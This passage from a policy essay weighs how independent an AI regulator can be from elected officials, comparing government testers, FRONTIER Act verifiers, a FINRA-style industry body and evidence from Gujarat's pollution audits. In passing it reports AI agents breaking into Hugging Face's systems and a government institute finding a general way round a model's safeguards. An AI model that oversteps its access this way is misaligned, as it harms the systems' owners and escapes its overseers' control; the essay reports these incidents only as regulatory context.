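Secrecy weakens the safeguards that other regulators rely on. Wilf-Townsend observes that officials can declare a model unfit for release and cite confidential evidence that neither Congress nor outside experts can assess. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Companies could then see that a competitor had failed, and in which category, without learning how to reproduce the dangerous capability.

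Finally, some mistakes are permanent. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did, but cannot recall one whose files other people have copied. Rogoff's formula gives equal weight to being too strict and too lax, so it understates the value of caution in such cases. Lohmann's override could correct for this if it were hard for ministers to release a model against the regulator's advice but easy to stop one temporarily. A president could use the power to stop models to punish a developer, so a stop order should expire quickly unless someone outside the president's control confirms the danger.

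### Different tasks, different degrees of independence

These arguments support different degrees of independence for different tasks an AI regulator might do. The table is a judgement based on the arguments, and Congress may be unable to adopt all of it under Slaughter.

| Task | Independence from ministers | What elected officials keep |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models and investigating incidents | High | Appointments, and a say in which dangers to study |
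| Writing the tests and technical standards | Fairly high | Approval of the members of the standards body |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | None | The whole decision, preferably in a statute |
| Licensing a particular model | Moderate | A slow and public override |
| Emergency orders | Low for the first few days, then high | The power to start an order but not to prolong it |

Accident investigation is the best precedent for independent fact-finding. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American plane crashes and publishes its findings, but cannot make rules or punish airlines. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in 1974, so it can criticise the department's aviation regulator. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a similar body for AI, as Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports. After OpenAI's agents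 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outsiders known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. The proposed body could demand documents and testimony, but only after a clear trigger and only about the incident that triggered the investigation.

Such a body would also be more likely than a licensing commission to survive a court challenge, because *Slaughter* may have left room for bodies that only investigate, though its power to compel evidence makes this less certain. The NTSB also has an advantage over AI testers, since it can usually examine what went wrong after a crash, while licensing a new model requires predicting what might go wrong.

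For technical standards, Nguyen and colleagues would accept industry money for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what counts as safe. Political control can also be limited. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) describes a group of securities regulators whose only power over the board that writes international accounting standards is to veto appointments to it.

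Nuclear power is the closest precedent for licensing, because a mistake can do lasting harm to people far away. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated American nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Sunstein cites the new commission as a precedent for an AI commission, but separating promotion from regulation is probably more relevant to AI than the commission's form. The Commerce Department promotes American technology companies and also tests their models, and an official responsible for both has a reason to overlook bad results. However, a slow licensing decision does less damage in nuclear power than in AI, because a reactor takes years to build and runs for decades.

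Aviation shows why separating a regulator from politicians is not enough. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA's dependence on Boeing's expertise was a more obvious weakness than its place inside the Transportation Department. An AI regulator would have the same problem, with fewer experts of its own.

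The case for letting ministers act is strongest for emergency orders, because ministers receive intelligence first and voters will hold them responsible for an attack. Rasser argues that Congress has to create both a credible evaluator and a legal power to act on its findings, since either is of little use alone. In his proposal, a review agency could issue a temporary order after a 72-hour emergency review. An independent body would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to give a written decision within 30 days or the order would lapse. The agency could also choose a smaller remedy, such as requiring the developer to fix a narrow weakness and monitor for misuse.

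The 30-day limit is too long for a case like the June shutdown, which prompted the proposal. That shutdown lasted 18 days, so it could have ended before anyone had to give a final written reason. Requiring provisional reasons at the end of the 72 hours, with any secret details in a classified annex, would let a developer challenge them while the order was still in force.

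## Can auditors outside government supply the missing independence?

Rasser's plan for emergency orders needs an independent body to check the government's findings. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can hardly create one inside the executive branch, because the president can dismiss the head of almost any agency there. Wilf-Townsend concludes that this independence must come from private organisations that the government supervises but does not run.

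People who favoured private auditors before the ruling mostly wanted speed and expertise, since agencies can take years to write a rule and pay civil service salaries. Wilf-Townsend adds the political reason that a commerce secretary can direct a government testing centre every day but can pressure a private auditor only occasionally, for example when its licence comes up for renewal. Private auditors could also give the public a second opinion in disputes like the one over the June shutdown.

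He does not think private auditors will or should be fully independent of the government. He would leave national security reviews to officials, and he warns that a badly designed private system could easily be worse than a well-designed agency. Much therefore depends on who chooses the auditors, who pays them and who can dismiss them.

### Verifiers that developers choose

The most detailed federal plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It relies on independent verification organisations, private assessors that the government licenses to judge a developer's safety arrangements.

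The commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary to license verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The under secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would then have to hire a licensed verifier.

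The verifier could see the developer's unredacted records and question its staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad result. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether that is enough. The verifier could not stop a release, but if it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model even if the under secretary disagreed.

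The bill also requires verifiers to make a value judgement. It defines a developer's safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The arguments about voters and expertise imply that elected officials should decide how much benefit justifies a given chance of mass death, but under the bill a firm hired by the developer would decide first. The under secretary would keep some control by approving the verifier's methods.

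Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it does not fix technical standards in law. Freedman's organisation, Fathom, likes that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licences if their work failed in practice.

The idea of competing private regulators comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In their scheme, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators, and each developer buys oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, developed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers who joined would gain protection from lawsuits over harm users cause with their models.

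Ball objects to a central public regulator partly because groups besides AI companies would try to influence it. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose work AI threatens, could lobby it to slow AI down, perhaps by requiring a licensed professional to check a model's output. He thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts in the open. He also expects Congress to underfund a regulator even if both parties support it, as happened with the office that enforces export controls on AI chips. And developers may share safety information more readily with a private body than with an agency that could use it against them.

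The point about funding is strong, but the one about lobbying is weaker, because a government official still has to license the private regulators, and the same groups can lobby that official. Ball accepts that the British and American AI institutes had, by most accounts, staffed themselves well, so he is not claiming that government cannot hire good people.

### Audits by law and by promise

Some states have moved faster than Congress. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. Connecticut's SB 5 creates a pilot programme for state-approved verification organisations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill after a technology trade group asked him to veto it.

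Gadinis reports that California registered AI inspectors in September, and he asks what they are supposed to inspect against, a question that applies to audits in general. The FRONTIER Act would also require an annual audit of a wider group of developers, but this auditor would check only whether a company had followed the safety framework it wrote for itself. An auditor with such a narrow task has few value judgements to make, but a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

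A president cannot dismiss the officials who enforce these state laws, though Congress can override the laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports Trahan's office as saying that the original bill would have brought the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Trahan's rewrite, which she summarised on 19 November, would leave the stricter ones in place. Lau and colleagues add that the rewrite would also require audits of developers whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. By the end of November, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text.

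The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with Trump in September 2026 also includes outside auditors, along with internal controls and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord, and the president's Super Intelligence Force sets its deadlines. The accord may improve safety, but it doesn't make anyone independent of the president.

### A self-regulatory body

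A self-regulatory organisation is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government supervisor. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American stockbrokers, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokers have to join FINRA and pay for it.

Several people proposed a FINRA for AI in 2026. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, dates his first proposal to April. Google published a version in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a body that industry would fund and the federal government would supervise, and he wanted it running before the end of the year. Under Google's plan, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

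Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, helped to develop another version for the White House. In July, Bloomberg reported that this body would answer to the SEC, but in September Gadinis wrote that under the Treasury's plan it would report to a Treasury official. Thomas argues that since *Slaughter* the choice of supervisor no longer affects independence. He would make the Commerce Department's testing centre the supervisor because it has the most relevant expertise.

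In his design, the private body's board provides the insulation. Its governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove one. Developers would elect the industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber these by two or three. A committee with an independent majority would nominate candidates for the independent seats. Each candidate would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones, and the supervisor could veto the candidate they chose.

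A levy on companies that sell computing power, within limits set by law, would fund the body. No single developer could then threaten to withdraw funding, and the levy should also raise enough to hire AI engineers, who Thomas estimates would cost about $1 million a year each. The body's staff would examine developers and test their models before release. A company that disputed a finding could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court.

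| | Verifier under the FRONTIER Act | Annual auditor under the FRONTIER Act | Thomas's self-regulatory body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | Developer, from licensed firms | Developer | Membership is compulsory |
| Who pays? | Developer | Developer | Levy on computing power |
| Who can end its role? | Developer, by hiring another; under secretary, by revoking its licence | Developer, by hiring another | Only the board can remove a governor |
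| What can it order? | Nothing | Nothing | Tests before release, extra monitoring, lighter penalties |
| What does government keep? | Licences, approval of methods, emergency orders | Power to sue developers | Veto over independent governors, approval of rules and budget, appeals |

The vetoes are a weakness of Thomas's board. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. With the same numbers and five-year terms, an AI board would have two or three independent seats fall vacant each year. A supervisor friendly to the industry could reject every candidate, and after three departures the industry governors would have a majority of 10 to 9. The industry governors could also get this result on their own by refusing to support any candidate. A rule that governors stay until someone replaces them would prevent this, but the industry governors could still approve only candidates they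 find comfortable. Nguyen and colleagues report similar worries about how the public members of FINRA's board change over time.

Thomas expects the developers to watch one another, since each gains when the body enforces a rule that costs its competitors more. That is plausible for rules that affect companies differently, but all the developers would gain from a weak rule on a danger that mainly threatens other people.

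### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on private auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories likely to cause heavy pollution had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But the factory chose and paid the auditor, and the regulator gave the reports only a cursory review because it did not believe them. Many audits were priced below the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

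Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They picked half of the factories at random in each region and changed four things for them:

- A random draw assigned each factory its auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
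- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat the measurements, and auditors knew that any reading had a 20% chance of such a check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

The technicians also visited some of the factories that kept the old system, where 29% of the auditors' readings falsely placed a factory within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously good result.

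Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Those factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings usually vary). The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

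Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, though other evidence from the second year suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to other industries.

Even so, the comparison raises a concern about the FRONTIER Act, because its verifiers resemble Gujarat's auditors under the old system. They would hold a licence, follow conflict-of-interest rules and risk losing the licence for bad work, but the developer would choose them. The bill forbids a developer to make payment for the annual audits depend on the result, but the developer could still hire a different verifier the following year.

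The bill does contain something like the technicians' visits. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. If officials ordered these assessments at random, verifiers would have to take the possibility of being checked seriously. But the assessments would become another means of political pressure if officials ordered them only for companies they disliked.

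Thomas's examiners would be closer to Gujarat's reformed auditors, since they would be paid from a levy and a developer could not replace them. But the factories there had no seats on the regulator's board.

### Few clients, and the lesson of credit ratings

An auditor has more reason to please a client if it has few others. Suppose that each client is worth the same to an auditor, that an honest bad report has a 60% chance of losing the client, and that an auditor caught in a false report loses its licence and therefore all its clients. Honesty then pays if the chance of being caught is greater than:

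60% / number of clients

If an auditor has 15 clients, the most that one Gujarat audit team could take on in a year, a 4% chance of being caught is enough to deter false reports. The chance has to be 30% with two clients and 60% with one. If someone other than the client assigns the auditor and the client cannot replace it, an honest report no longer loses the auditor any business, and even a small chance of being caught is enough.

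These figures are invented, but the problem is realistic for AI. Only a few developers would be large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, so each would be an important client. The threat of revoking a licence is also less believable if there are only two or three verifiers, because revoking one could leave developers with nobody to hire. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence from the industry. These reports might reveal the problem early, but the office could not correct it.

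The same incentives can work badly even in a licensed and prestigious profession such as credit rating. A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them, and many countries' financial rules rely on these ratings. High ratings on bundles of risky mortgages contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this happened. In one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with customers, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. This suggests the agency knew enough to rate the debt more accurately. The other study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the first agency had more business at stake.

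Reforms after earlier accounting scandals and after the crisis restricted conflicts of interest and required more disclosure, but Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed who auditors depend on. Three former heads of the SEC told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. A law that assigned AI auditors at random from the start might meet the same resistance from developers, who would have to show their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not chosen.

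Under Fathom's proposal, a verifier would lose its licence if its work failed in practice. This works for failures that happen often and do limited harm. But an AI verifier's worst error might come to light in a catastrophe, much as the rating agencies' errors came to light in a crisis. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from being sued over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms would do the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but the protection removes another reason to be careful.

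Repeating a measurement is also harder for AI. A technician in Gujarat could return to the same chimney a few weeks later, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled way to measure the risks of an AI model. A second team could repeat a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, but it could not check in the same way whether a verifier was right to call a company's safeguards adequate, because two honest experts might disagree.

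### What must the government keep?

American law also limits how independent a private regulator can be. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body cannot exercise government power without government control. Thomas explains that a self-regulatory organisation's rules therefore cannot take effect until its supervisor approves them. Some courts have indicated that the supervisor must also be able to rewrite the rules. Giving a private body sole power to enforce them would raise the same problem under the doctrine.

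For example, in 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a new private horse racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could reject the authority's rules but not change them. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to change them. Four years later, *Slaughter* put the commission under the president's control.

A private AI regulator would be in the same position. The more it could order developers to do, the more power its supervisor would need over it, and the president can dismiss the supervisor. Thomas would limit this influence by letting the supervisor rewrite rules only on listed subjects, after public comment and with reasons a court could review. This is similar to Lohmann's override for central banks.

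Calling a body private may not be enough for courts to treat it as private. After accounting scandals in 2001 and 2002, Congress created a nonprofit corporation to oversee auditors and had the SEC appoint its board. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated that board as part of the government and struck down part of its members' protection from dismissal. Thomas suggests that Congress might name the first independent governors of an AI body in the law. That would invite the same challenge, so a selection committee with few government members looks safer, though courts might still object.

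Auditors who only report their findings, and standards that governments are free to ignore, should cause less legal trouble. Gadinis prefers this approach. A committee of accountants began writing international accounting standards in 1973, and he describes it as a club for its first quarter-century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who gave up their links with accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. But the change took nearly thirty years, and the SEC controlled the access to American investors that the committee wanted.

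Even a verifier that cannot give orders needs a government licence, and the FRONTIER Act protects verifiers from the AI industry much more carefully than from the government. An applicant has to prove its independence from developers, but the licensing rules do not mention independence from politicians. The under secretary would have to revoke a licence if new technology had made a verifier's methods obsolete, and AI changes so fast that an official could say this of almost any method. Expert panels could advise on such decisions but not make them.

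Officials could also prevent the system from starting. Developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the under secretary first licensing one that can take on the work. An administration that rejected every applicant as inadequate would delay the requirement indefinitely without repealing anything.

Government contracts can also weaken a verifier's independence. A verifier that also sells services to the Pentagon could lose business worth far more than its AI work if it offends the administration. Wilf-Townsend suggests longer contracts and licences, which officials could end only through a formal process. He recognises that these would also reduce public control over a verifier that does poor work.

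Having many verifiers would make political pressure harder to apply, since an official would have to threaten several firms to be sure of a result. But if developers can choose their verifier, having many also makes it easier to find a lenient one. Random assignment would avoid that trade-off. The draw would need to be public, because an official who controlled it could send a disfavoured company to the harshest verifier every year.

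### The case for government testers

The strongest reason to keep testing inside government is secrecy. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires information that officials will not share widely, and the results may be dangerous too. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Thomas notes that foreign nationals cannot get the necessary security clearances, which shrinks an already small pool of experts. Gottheimer's bill for compulsory review by the National Security Agency rests on similar concerns.

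Government testers also have no clients to lose. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost no formal independence, yet Gadinis reports that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, found a general way round the model's safeguards and published the result. This shows that a public body can publish unwelcome findings even without formal protection from politicians. It is less clear that a body in Washington would publish such findings about a company the president favoured, since British ministers had less to lose from embarrassing an American developer.

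It isn't clear that private testers have more staff than government, either. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent a month in spring 2026 examining unreleased models at four companies at once. That access was impressive, but it also suggests that few organisations can do this work. Thomas concedes that Congress could give a public agency high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, but he objects that it has never given a regulator all three, while it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory bodies.

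Government testers could examine dangers that can't be assessed without classified information, while private auditors could check whether developers control their models, report incidents and keep their promises. Wilf-Townsend recommends roughly this division. This division would leave the power to stop a model on security grounds, which was at issue in the June shutdown, with officials the president can dismiss. If a private auditor had already reported on Fable 5, the report could not have stopped the Commerce Department from sending its letter, but it would have given Congress and the courts some evidence that came from neither Anthropic nor the government.
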